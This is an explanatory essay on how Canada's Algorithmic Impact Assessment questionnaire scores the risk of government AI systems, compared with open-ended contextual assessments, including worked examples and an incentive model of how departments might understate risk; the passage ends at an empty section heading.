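# Fixed risk-scoring questionnaires and contextual assessment of AI system risk

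## Two ways to judge the risk of an AI system

An impact assessment is an organisation's study of the harm a project may do and ways to reduce it, carried out before the project goes ahead. Governments have long required these studies for roads, pipelines and databases of personal records, and some have recently begun to require them for AI systems. There are two main ways to do one. A scored questionnaire is a fixed list of questions whose answers carry set points that add up to a risk level. A contextual assessment is an open-ended study of one system in the setting where people will use it, including the people it will affect. The main working example of a scored questionnaire is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which federal departments must complete for software that makes or supports administrative decisions.

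One Canadian system shows the difference. Employment Insurance is the federal benefit for people out of work. When new information about a claim comes in, the department in charge has to recalculate what it paid. About 300,000 of these recalculations have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. To cut the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many small decision trees, to sort old claims by whether the benefit would go up, go down or stay the same. The department can then close the "no change" files so that officers can work on the rest.

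Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, published on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in April 2024, lists the answers that a senior economic analyst in the department gave about this software. The software received four points for using personal information and four more for drawing on several sources of data. It received none for the vulnerability of its clients or the stakes of its decisions, because the analyst answered that the clients were not particularly vulnerable and the stakes were not very high. The analyst rated the likely effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point, the minimum for that question. The raw impact score, which is the total number of points from answers that indicate risk, was 30, and 18 of those points came from questions about data. This score put the software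 at Level I, the lowest of the four impact levels that determine which safeguards a system must have.

Someone making a contextual assessment would probably start with the claimant whose file the software misclassifies. The analyst did name the worst case, a person owed more money whose file the software puts in the "no change" group. For a similar, earlier model, Employment and Social Development Canada put the likely loss to such a person at $300 (the median) or $900 (the average). An average three times the median means that some people stood to lose far more than $300. The assessor would ask who these people are, whether those who held several short jobs in a year are more likely to be among them, and how losing $900 would affect a household without a wage.

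The assessor would also ask what happens after a mistake. Officers spot-check some closed files at random, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant gets in touch. But the department doesn't have to give notice for a Level I system, only publish a general explanation, so claimants may not know they have a reason to get in touch. The assessor could ask claimants and the officers who take their calls. The department consulted five groups inside government and nobody outside it. By contrast, staff at the *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a project of the American research institute Data & Society, evaluate a system in the places where it would operate and base the assessment on dialogue with affected people, meaning those whom the system's outputs help or harm, whether or not they use it themselves.

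### Where impact assessment came from

The practice comes from American environmental law. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst writes in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that federal agencies used to settle environmental questions case by case, without routinely considering a project's effects or the alternatives to it. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969 and took effect in 1970, required agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the human environment. Courts applied the Act to every project that needed federal money or a federal permit, so private companies have been writing these statements for as long as governments have.

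Under the Act, agencies had to reply formally to every public comment on a statement, even one outside their remit. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), this duty helped to open up their decision-making. People harmed by an agency's decision could also go to court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how such lawsuits over polluting projects in poor and already degraded areas, together with growing public concern about environmental racism, led to an executive order that told agencies to consider environmental justice.

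Lawmakers then applied the idea to information. A 2002 US law required federal agencies to assess how their systems affected privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment whenever their handling of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

Proposals for algorithms soon followed. In 2016 a group of AI fairness researchers published a "social impact statement" for algorithms, a set of questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. Selbst considers it the first public call of its kind. Early in 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, urged the city's planned task force on automated decisions to adopt a similar framework in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018). It published the full version that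 April.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a framework modelled partly on environmental impact statements. Before committing to a system, a public agency would publish a self-assessment, which is an assessment completed by the organisation that builds or uses the system. The agency would also take public comments, let outside researchers examine the system once it was running, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. The report used the example of New Orleans, where the police had used predictive software from Palantir without the public knowing. After journalists exposed this, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argued that assessing the software beforehand would have brought out the objections earlier and might have led the city to reject it.

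Canada's version took shape at about the same time. Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that sets rules for federal departments, made the case for it in a short paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Corriveau described an impact assessment as an analysis of an initiative's possible consequences, done to recommend how to deploy it. A federal directive made the questionnaire compulsory in 2019. For *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) searched for risk assessment frameworks in November 2022 and selected 16 that gave reasonably concrete methods, including nine published by government agencies.

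According to Selbst, these varied schemes share two aims. The first is to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while it is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that outsiders can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules.

### Selbst's three models

Selbst sorts the proposals for algorithms into three models. The most demanding follows the environmental statement, and it includes AI Now's framework and an earlier proposal of his own about policing. The agency or company behind the system writes a detailed account of how it designed the system, what effects it expects and which reasonable alternatives it rejected. This account may run to hundreds of pages. Excess length is an old complaint about environmental statements, and Selbst cites a description of one with a thousand pages and 28 appendices. The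 agency or company publishes a draft for public comment and must respond to the comments in the final version. Anyone interested can therefore read it, from residents to rival experts.

The European data protection assessment covers similar ground. The organisation that handles the data systematically describes what it will do, its justification and the planned safeguards, though no rule explicitly requires it to discuss the options it rejected. The main difference is who sees the result. The outside reader is the national data protection authority, which, as Reisman and colleagues note, the organisation must consult if it finds the risk to be high. Official guidance recommends publishing a summary, but the organisation does not have to publish anything. Selbst sees some merit in this arrangement for the private sector, since companies will take part more willingly if the process does not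 expose them to competitors, but he warns that without publicity a regulator can more easily fall under the influence of the firms it oversees.

Selbst's remaining model is the questionnaire, and his example is Canada's AIA. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which covers the safeguards and consultation meant to reduce that risk. A department's own staff fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into service. The Secretariat advises them to assemble a team with mixed expertise and oversees departments' compliance with the directive. Departments must publish the final results in English and French on the government's open data website, so in this respect the questionnaire is closer to the environmental statement than the European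 assessment is.

### Choices that often travel together

These models involve three separate decisions: whether questions are closed or open, whether answers earn points, and whether the organisation assesses itself or someone else does. A government can combine these decisions in almost any way, so placing the models on a single line from quick, numerical self-grading to slow, independent, written inquiry is misleading.

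A closed question offers a list of answers to choose from, while an open question lets the respondent write an answer. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has a closed question about who controls the data, with choices that include the federal government, another Canadian government and the private sector. Selbst compares such questions with an open version, in which the developer would describe every source of training data, explain why it chose them and state the effects it expects from the choice. Real forms mix the two. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of how Canada sorts visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the published assessment called for a long written explanation. However, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) attaches a description box to many of the closed questions. For example, a department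 that rates the harm to people's economic interests as moderate must also explain why.

A questionnaire doesn't have to be scored. Canada's AIA gives points only for closed answers and publishes the written ones unscored. The social impact statement of 2016 was a list of questions with no total, and of the three assessment forms that students worked with in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, only Canada's turned closed answers into a number. An assessment can also use numbers without a scored questionnaire. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) summary* (2023) for its mail and document-scanning services gives a number to each kind of risk, including a 1 for inconvenience to the individual and a 3 for financial harm. Similarly, an assessor who had spent months among Employment Insurance claimants could still rate the software on a scale from one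 to four. That rating would record a judgement about one system, whereas the points on a scored questionnaire are fixed before anyone has looked at the system.

Either kind of assessment can be done by the organisation behind a project or by outsiders, although people tend to associate self-assessment with forms and outside assessment with long studies. The agency or developer that wants a project normally produces its environmental statement, and an outside inspector can fill in a scored questionnaire. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared impact assessments in five fields, from human rights to public finance, and found ten components common to all of them. They listed the method and the assessors as separate components, and considered it crucial that assessors be independent both of the organisation behind the project and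 of the body that judges the result. That independence is hard to secure because, as Selbst points out, private assessors would probably depend for their income on the companies they assess.

Some arrangements fall in between. At Level II, one level above the Employment Insurance software, Canada's rules have called for some form of peer review. The department still makes the assessment, and the reviewer can be a university researcher or an expert from another part of government.

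Separating these choices makes it easier to see which one an argument about scoring concerns. For instance, the complaint that a department judges its own work applies to a three-hundred-page statement as much as to Canada's AIA, so it is an objection to self-assessment rather than to scoring.

Supporters of fixed scoring claim that set questions with set points make it harder for developers to understate risk, whether deliberately, through wishful thinking or out of ignorance. They also claim that a standard score helps the public take part, because people can read it, compare it with the scores of other systems and dispute it. Critics object that questions written in advance for every system will miss harms specific to the setting where a particular system is used.

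## How a questionnaire turns answers into a risk level

Both the claims for fixed scoring and the objection to it depend on how the points work. Departments could answer every question honestly and still get misleading risk levels if the points or the rules for combining them were poor. Canada's AIA is easy to check because the government publishes the tool's maximum scores and source code, along with the completed forms.

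### From answers to points

The 65 risk questions on the current form are worth up to 169 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides them into six areas:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
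| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment; how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Source, sensitivity, accuracy and bias of the information | 16 | 55 |

Impact and data each make up about a third of the total, with data making up slightly more. The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. Four of them cover consultation (10 points), and the other 37 cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy (67 points).

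The Government of Canada publishes the questionnaire's source code under an open licence. In the code, every answer has a label that ends in its number of points, or weight. A "Yes" labelled "item1-3" is worth three points, and a "No" labelled "item2-0" is worth none. A programmer can change a weight by editing only that last number.

The weights are a matter of judgement. The Secretariat sets the points for a question by deciding how significant it is compared with the other questions, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Kaye interviewed two of the Secretariat's staff for the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

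Completed forms show how many points some answers added to a system's score. In version 0.10.0, an earlier version of the form, a system got four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources of data, connecting to other IT systems, and making assessments that call for judgement or discretion. It got three points each for having vulnerable clients and for operating in a setting of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. For each kind of harm, "little to no impact" added one point and "moderate impact" added two.

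The kind of decision has little effect on the score. In the 2025 wording published by the Government of Canada, the question about it has eight boxes to tick, and the maximum for the area is also eight points. One ticked box earned one point on the employment insurance form, so each box is presumably worth one. If so, a system that helps to investigate crimes gets the same point on this question as one that issues commercial fishing licences.

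Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* has around 80 questions and takes at least 35 minutes to complete. It shows respondents the impact level, the raw impact score, the mitigation score and the current score, which is the raw impact score after any deduction for safeguards.

The level depends on the current score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. With a maximum of 169, Level II covers scores from 44 to 84. Because the bands use whole percentages, there are small gaps between them. A score of 43, for example, is 25.4%, which falls between Levels I and II, and the Secretariat's guide has no rule for it.

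### The deduction for safeguards

A department can lower its score by reporting safeguards. The software takes 15% off the raw impact score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of the attainable maximum, and nothing otherwise. The maximum is 77, so a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the reduction.

Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 or more the software deducts 14.25 points from the raw score, leaving 80.75, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. In version 0.10.0, a department could earn the deciding point with a measure as small as removing identifying details from personal information or preparing a concept case for an internal review board.

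The deduction changes the level only when the raw impact score is just above a boundary. Under the current maximum, a system with 87 to 99 points can fall from Level III to Level II, while a system with 110 points loses 16.5 and stays at Level III. No system can fall by more than one level, because the deduction is never more than 15% of the scale and each band covers about a quarter of it. Once a system has a level, only a new assessment can lower it, even if the duties that come with that level have been carried out.

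The software also doesn't match safeguards to risks. Thorough record-keeping and a privacy review help a department reach the threshold, and the software then deducts the 15% from the whole score, including any points for harm to people's health that neither measure would prevent.

The department of Public Works and Government Services used the questionnaire to assess a prototype AI assistant for staff who work through a backlog of problems with public servants' pay. The assistant had a raw impact score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. Because 37 was just over 80% of that version's maximum mitigation score of 46, the software took 15% off the raw score. This left 45.9, which the software rounded to a current score of 46. The deduction did not change the risk level, because 54 and 46 were both in Level II under that version's maximum of 126 risk points.

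The published results fit a fixed maximum better than one that shrinks when some questions don't apply to a system, though the word "attainable" might suggest the latter. The federal immigration department, IRCC (2023), reported a system with 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, which got no deduction. If its attainable maximum had been 43 or lower, 35 points would have been enough. The pay assistant did get the deduction with 37, so its maximum can't have been higher than 46. Assuming both departments used the same version of the questionnaire, a fixed maximum of 46 explains both results. A fixed maximum would also make the deduction harder to get for a system that uses no personal information, since some of the points are for privacy measures that such a system doesn't need.

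### The employment insurance form, answer by answer

The employment insurance software scored 30 points on version 0.10.0 of the form. The maximum for that version was 126, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to it, so the score was 23.8%, which is within Level I. The 30 points shouldn't be divided by the current maximum of 169, because the current form has different questions.

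The software scored 18 points for data. It got four points each for using personal information, drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems, and two more because the information affects the people it describes. The remaining four points were for the data's security classification, who controls it, who collected the training data and who collected the input data.

Seven of the other 12 points were unavoidable. The analyst who completed the form for Employment and Social Development Canada chose the lowest option for reversibility, for duration and for all five kinds of harm, but those options still add one point each. The form added two more points for partial automation, two because the department could not deliver the service on time without the software, and one because the decision concerned social assistance.

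Some of the unscored written explanations contain very little information. When asked why the effect on people's rights would be small, the analyst wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. The analyst gave the same paragraph as the answer to six questions, including those about how long the effects would last and about equality, dignity and privacy.

Two of the scored answers that the department published contradict each other. In the data section, the analyst said the software would connect to other IT systems, which added four risk points. In the privacy section, the analyst said the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which added one mitigation point.

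None of the scored questions the analyst answered was about how often the model makes mistakes. The analyst wrote in one explanation that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. On the form for a similar, earlier model, Employment and Social Development Canada had put the chance that a recalculation would change the benefit at around 10%. If that also holds for these claims, a clerk who marked every file "no change" would be right about 90% of the time. The model may do better, depending on what the department meant by 90%, but the questionnaire score would be the same either way.

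The software was three points short of a clear Level II, which would have required a peer review and a notice to claimants. The same analyst had answered "yes" to the question about intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation on the form for the earlier model, but "no" on the later form. A second "yes" would have added three points, bringing the score to 33, or 26%, and putting the software in Level II. The deduction for safeguards did not apply because the mitigation score of 29 was only 63% of the maximum.

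The earlier model had scored lower, with 27 points, but was still rated Level II. If the bands were the same, the analyst must have used a version of the form with a maximum score below 108. A score therefore can't be interpreted without the version number, and the results page shows points and a level but no percentage.

### What adding points assumes

The assumptions behind adding up the scores are easier to see with a hypothetical example. A program decides, with no officer involved, whether drug makers may release batches of an injectable medicine to hospitals. Laboratory staff enter test results, and the program applies fixed rules to them. It uses no personal information. If it approves a contaminated batch, patients could die.

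Scoring this program under version 0.10.0 takes some guesswork, because the completed forms discussed here show points only for the milder answers. Suppose that the four options for each kind of harm, for reversibility and for duration are worth one, two, three and four points. Suppose also that very high stakes add three points, as vulnerable clients do, and that full automation adds four, twice as many as partial automation. The program then compares with the employment insurance software as follows:

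| Questions | Employment insurance software | Invented medicine program |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of not using the system | 2 | 0 |
| Vulnerable clients | 0 | 3 |
| Very high stakes | 0 | 3 |
| Kind of decision | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of automation | 2 | 4 |
| Reversibility and duration | 2 | 8 |
| Five kinds of harm | 5 | 8 |
| Data | 18 | 3 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** | **30** |

Both systems score 30 points, which puts them at Level I. A careful respondent might say that a fatal error also has a very high impact on patients' rights, which would add three points and move the program to Level II. It would still score 21 points below the pay assistant, a prototype that used synthetic data and left every decision to staff.

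The tie occurs because adding points makes different kinds of harm interchangeable at fixed rates. Under these values, raising the rating for health from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" adds three points, while connecting to another IT system adds four. If the medicine program were harmless to health but fetched its test results from another system, and every other answer stayed the same, it would score one point more than the dangerous version, a result few people would defend.

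The harm questions can add points for a benefit. The department of Public Works and Government Services rated the pay assistant's effect on health and well-being as "moderate", which added two points to the raw impact score. It explained that the assistant would take over repetitive tasks, making staff less stressed and more satisfied with their jobs.

Adding points also treats the steps between answers as equal. The categories "little", "moderate", "high" and "very high" have an order but no fixed distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes the errors that can result from doing arithmetic with such categories.

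Suppose the medicine program has a very high impact on health, worth four points, and little impact on economic interests, worth one point, for a total of five. A second, over-cautious version rejects too many good batches, which causes some shortages and costs drug makers a lot of money. Its impact is moderate on health (two points) and high on economic interests (three points), so it also scores five. If the four impact levels were instead worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the first version would score 9 and the second 6. If they were worth 1, 4, 5 and 6, the first would score 7 and the second 9. All three scales keep the answers in the same order, but whether one version scores higher, and which one, depends on the scale.

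*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* proposes replacing ranks with measured quantities and probability distributions. For the medicine program, an assessor could estimate how many contaminated batches would get through in a year and how many patients each would harm. It's much less clear what the assessor would count for dignity or autonomy, which Canada's form also covers.

Many low answers can outweigh one grave harm. The medicine program has the highest rating for health and for irreversibility, but it has almost no points for data, which is enough to keep it in Level I. This problem doesn't depend on the guessed values. On the current form, a system that earned every available point for project, decision and impact, and none in the other three areas, would score 82 out of 169, or 49%, which is Level II. Few real systems would have such uneven scores, but the example shows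 how much of the scale a system can't reach if it is dangerous only because of what it does to people. Setting the level by the worst single answer would avoid this, but it would put many more systems in the top levels.

Overlapping questions are also a problem because a single fact can earn points several times. The employment insurance software got two mitigation points for having an audit trail that records all its recommendations or decisions, two because the key decision points are identifiable in it, and one because it indicates all the decision points. One good logging feature could earn all five points, while consulting anyone outside the federal government was worth one point in the same version.

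The best-known critique of this kind of tool is about risk matrices, tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. Cox also noted that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

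These proofs don't apply directly to Canada's AIA, because it adds up points and has no separate rating for likelihood. But its four bands are similarly coarse. Scores of 44 and 84 both fall in Level II, while a score of 87 falls in a different level.

Because there is no separate rating for likelihood, respondents also have to combine likelihood and severity in one answer. In version 0.10.0 they chose what the impact "will likely be", so a respondent could reasonably choose "little to no impact" for the medicine program if contaminated batches were very rare. Another respondent, thinking of the deaths, could choose "very high impact". The 2025 wording, about impacts that a decision "could have", points more towards the worst case.

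*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post about the work of the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, argues that both the scores and the weights in weighted scoring can be highly subjective. On Canada's form, the Secretariat's staff choose the weights and the department's staff choose the answers, so a score such as 30 combines two sets of judgements without showing either.

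### What the score is for

In the 2018 design note, Corriveau called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" and wrote that the team had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. At that stage, the team planned to code each answer under five headings: effects on people, businesses and communities; effects on government operations; the complexity of the system; data management; and procedural fairness. Corriveau proposed a workshop at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where researchers could try out other ways of scoring. The finished tool sets the level from a single total of risk points, less any deduction for safeguards.

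The designers respond to the measurement problem by saying that the score is meant only to decide which set of duties a system gets. In 2018, Corriveau described the level as what would determine a project's requirements. Six years later, Dawn Hall, one of the two officials Kaye interviewed, similarly explained that the scoring is a way to tie the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. On this view, the points only have to put each system on the right side of three boundaries between levels, so a system with 60 points need not be twice as harmful as one with 30.

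This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Putting two systems at the same level doesn't imply that they would do equal harm, and the exact spacing of the answers doesn't matter for a system far from a boundary. But it doesn't address the medicine program, which gets the lightest duties even though its mistakes could kill people. Sorting systems into tiers still requires the more dangerous ones to score higher, at least most of the time.

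The government's wording also makes the score sound like a measurement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says the raw impact score "measures the risks of the automation" and defines Level I as "little to no impact". Someone who looks up the employment insurance software will probably read that definition as a finding about claimants, even though more than half of the points came from questions about data.

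Kaye warns that scores from AI governance tools can create new risks when people misinterpret them, especially if the tool has little documentation. Kaye also warns that reducing complicated legal ideas to a number can strip away their context. One such idea is disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. These warnings draw on the World Privacy Forum's 2023 review of such tools worldwide, not on a test of Canada's form.

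Corriveau's note proposed running as many real cases as possible through the questionnaire to see whether the risk levels matched what people expected. This test suits a score used to assign duties. Experts would first agree on the right level for a range of systems, including some that use little data but could do serious harm. They would then count how many the questionnaire rates too high and how many too low.

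## Does fixed scoring make developers less likely to understate risk?

Even well-chosen points can't put a system at the right level if the answers are too favourable. The people who answer Canada's questionnaire work for the department that wants the system, and a lower level means fewer duties for them. Supporters of fixed scoring say that set questions and points limit how much they can understate a risk. Whether that is true depends partly on why they would understate it.

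### Deliberate, wishful and ignorant understatement

A team can understate risk deliberately, by leaving out a harm it knows about. It can do so wishfully, by interpreting the facts too favorably, for example by calling a month without benefits a "moderate" loss because most claimants eventually get the money. It can also do so out of ignorance, because it never found out about the harm.

Research on self-assessment gives reasons to expect all three. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. People tend to give answers that reflect well on them, especially when a regulation requires the assessment. Those who know least about a safeguard also tend to be least aware of the gaps in their knowledge. People become more optimistic when a favourable answer saves them work. The paper doesn't measure these biases, and it is about software that companies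 use to assess their own compliance with cybersecurity law, not about harm to the public. Still, a civil servant who assesses a department's own software is in much the same position.

Assessors' lack of knowledge seems to have been a real problem in Canada. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, IT departments often ran the early assessments. Deshaies, one of the two officials in charge of the tool, suggested that computing experts with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to complete them. Hall, the other official, said the immigration department's assessments had improved once it brought in people from more disciplines.

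A fixed list of questions can help when developers understate a risk because they haven't considered it. A programmer who has never wondered whether a decision can be reversed, or how it affects people with disabilities, has to think about it long enough to choose an answer. An unscored form with the same questions would be just as good a reminder, so this benefit doesn't come from the scoring.

### The argument for a fixed form

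Darbyshire (2022), who managed responsible AI at the scientific publisher Elsevier, argued for Canada's tool in *In Praise of the Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment framework*, an article for the British trade association techUK. She welcomed the tool's small number of free-text boxes because she thought having fewer would make people less likely to write something like "my system has no possible negative impacts" in every one.

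The full argument for fixed scoring has four premises, and Darbyshire's is the first:

1. Closed questions leave developers no room to write that a system does no harm.
2. Many of the answers are facts that someone else can check.
3. Officials set the points in advance, so developers don't decide how much each risk matters.
4. Departments publish their answers, so outsiders can compare them with the answers for similar systems.

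If all four premises were true, a developer who wanted a low score would have to publish a specific false answer that somebody could disprove, which most people would hesitate to do. Darbyshire argued only for the premise about free text and gave no data for it.

### Closed answers can still deny harm

A closed question replaces the blank box with a list of answers, but the list can include the same denial of risk that a developer could have written in the box. Canada's form offers "little to no impact", and the analyst who assessed the employment insurance software chose it for all five kinds of harm. Every system gets at least the one point that this option adds, so the point doesn't distinguish an honest low answer from a wishful one.

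A ticked box may even attract less suspicion than a written answer. Someone who read "no possible negative impacts" five times on a form about people's benefits would probably doubt that the author had thought about it, whereas five ticks in the lowest box look like the result of an assessment.

Closed answers are also easy to reuse. Kekatos and colleagues inspected the code of two EU-funded platforms that help small companies comply with several cybersecurity laws and standards at once. The platforms link similar questions. When a user answers one of them, the software writes the same answer onto every linked question and attaches the same evidence. The paper estimates the number of answers that result from one as

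A ≈ 1 + k(F − 1),

where F is the number of laws and standards the company is working through and k is the average number of links from a question to each of the others. With four sets of rules and three links, one answer becomes ten. In the paper's example, a user answers "yes" to a question about known vulnerabilities and attaches a scan that covered only one of a product's three components. The software then records four claims that all rest on the incomplete scan. A paragraph about one particular product would be harder to reuse like this without someone noticing that it didn't fit.

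### Which answers someone can check

The premise about checking is stronger. Whether a system uses personal information and who collected its training data are matters of fact, and an auditor with the right documents could settle either question in an afternoon. A false answer would also be hard to explain as a difference of opinion, so a fixed form with regular checks should discourage developers from deliberately understating facts.

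It would do much less about severity. No document can prove that the effect on someone's dignity is "moderate" rather than "high", and many of the impact questions on Canada's form call for this kind of judgement. Kekatos and colleagues describe a similar divide in cybersecurity, where automatic monitoring can confirm many technical safeguards but works poorly for organisational ones such as staff training.

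This also weakens the premise about set points. Although the Secretariat sets the points for each rating, the department still decides which rating to give. Fixed points stop a developer from arguing that privacy matters less than speed, but a developer who believes this can rate the privacy impact as small and get the same result.

No one is required to check the facts routinely, either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to "be prepared to provide the documentary evidence upon request". Its Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance with the directive, but it also helps departments interpret and answer the questions. Privacy officials are supposed to review the form before publication, and departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. These people could catch some errors in their own fields, but none of them has to confirm every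 answer.

Peer reviewers examine the form and its supporting documents only for systems rated Level II or higher. A department that understates the risk enough to get a Level I rating therefore avoids the review that might have exposed the understatement. The employment insurance software was rated Level I, and a reader could have found the contradiction in its published form without inside knowledge.

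### Shading answers near a boundary

Because the points are public, a department can see which answers matter most. Suppose a system scores 88 out of 169, or 52%, which puts it at Level III. With four points fewer, it would score 84, or 50%, and drop to Level II, where the rules on peer review and human involvement are lighter.

A department could lower its score by four points in several ways. On version 0.10.0 of the form, changing a single answer could be enough, because some were worth four points. Changing an impact from "moderate" to "little to no impact" removed one point, so a department could also lower four ratings by one step each. If the current form uses similar values, none of those four changes would look unreasonable alone. The honest way to lower the score is to earn the deduction for safeguards, which would also bring this system to Level II but could take months of work.

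Departments can also test different answers before settling on a final version. The Government of Canada says on the online form that answers stay on the respondent's own computer, where the government can't see them, and that respondents can save a form and load it again later. A team can change an answer, see how the level changes and keep the version it prefers, and there is no central record of the earlier drafts. This privacy may help people explore a design's risks more freely, but it also makes it easy to understate those risks.

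Hiding the points would make it harder for departments to aim for a level, but it would also stop the public from examining the points and make it harder for outsiders to detect understated risk. If departments often understated risk to get a lower level, scores would cluster just below the boundaries between levels, with few just above them. Economists look for similar clusters around tax thresholds. Looking for this pattern wouldn't yet work in Canada, because only about two dozen published assessments have been counted, and departments completed them on different versions of the form with different maximum scores.

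Comparing individual answers is more promising. Anyone who reads the forms for the two employment insurance models together can ask why the analyst's answer about public scrutiny changed. At least one immigration lawyer uses the published assessments to understand decisions about clients, according to an interview in an account of the tool carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But comparison only exposes a department that answers differently from others. It would miss the error if every department rated the same kind of harm too low.

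### What departments do when they don't know

The Secretariat's guidance is to "select the lowest score option" if the answer to a question is unknown. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fixed scoring limits understatement.

Two departments could build identical systems and get different scores. If one investigates thoroughly and finds risks that earn four points on each of five questions, its total is 100, or 59%, which puts its system at Level III. If the other doesn't investigate, it follows the guidance and chooses an option worth nothing on each of the five questions. Its total is 80, or 47%, which puts its system at Level II. The second department gets the lower level because it knows less about its system, even though it followed the instructions honestly.

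The published form may not show whether a department answered "no" because it had checked or because it didn't know, unless the department explained its answer in a description box.

The instruction makes some sense at the start of a project, when a department may not have chosen the data or the model, because treating every unknown as a serious risk would give many unfinished ideas a high risk level. The department should know more when it completes the form again just before the system goes into service, but the guidance doesn't limit the instruction to the first attempt.

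On the mitigation questions, however, the instruction is cautious, because choosing the lowest score means claiming no credit for a safeguard that may not exist. The Secretariat could make the risk questions equally cautious by telling departments to choose the highest score when they don't know the answer. Departments would then have a reason to find out, because investigating could only lower their score or leave it unchanged. As a compromise, the Secretariat could allow "unknown" as a separate answer during design and count it as the highest score in the final version.

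### A small model of the incentives

A simple calculation shows when deliberate understatement pays. Let D be the value of the duties that a department avoids, p the chance that someone catches it, and C what it loses if caught, on top of having to carry out the duties after all. The expected gain from understating the risk is

(1 − p)D − pC.

Understatement pays whenever p is below D/(D + C).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 departments each have a system just above a boundary between risk levels, and that dropping a level would save each department $100,000. An oversight office has 80 working days a year. It needs two days to check the facts on a closed form and ten to investigate an open-ended report fully, so it can examine either 40 forms or eight reports. Assume that its checks always find a false statement of fact on a form or a gap in a report.

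A department loses $200,000 if it is caught giving a false answer, but only $100,000 if it is caught writing a vague paragraph, because it can then say that it never denied the risk. Journalists or researchers would expose 2% of false answers even without official checks. Severity ratings are a matter of judgement, so the office could show that a rating was indefensible only 5% of the time.

| How the department understates the risk | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected gain |
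|---|---|---|---|
| False factual answer on a closed form, with checks | 40% | $200,000 | −$20,000 |
| False factual answer on a closed form, no official checks | 2% | $200,000 | $94,000 |
| Low severity rating on a closed form, with checks | 5% | $200,000 | $85,000 |
| Vague paragraph in an open report, with checks | 8% | $100,000 | $84,000 |

Only the first kind of understatement loses money. The closed form has an advantage in this model because it takes less work to check, so the same office can examine five times as many departments. Without the checks, a false tick earns slightly more than a vague paragraph, which is why the weak checking in Canada matters so much to the argument.

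The checks would also lead a calculating department to answer the factual questions truthfully and understate the severity ratings. At a 5% chance of detection, understating them would be unprofitable only if the department stood to lose more than $1.9 million when caught. It would be cheaper to replace severity ratings with factual questions, such as how many people the system affects and the largest sum one of them could lose.

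On a scored form, a department gains from understating an answer only if the change moves its system to a lower risk level. A system with 110 points, for example, stays at Level III if its department lowers the score by four. The temptation to understate risk is therefore concentrated near the boundaries between levels, and an oversight office could concentrate its checks there too. This is an advantage over open reports, where softening any sentence might improve the reader's opinion of the system.

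The model only covers deliberate understatement. A team that believes its system is harmless, or that never discovered the problem, isn't weighing the odds of being caught. Penalties might persuade such teams to investigate more carefully before they answer, but not if they can choose the lowest score whenever they don't know the answer.

### Why open reports tend to be vague

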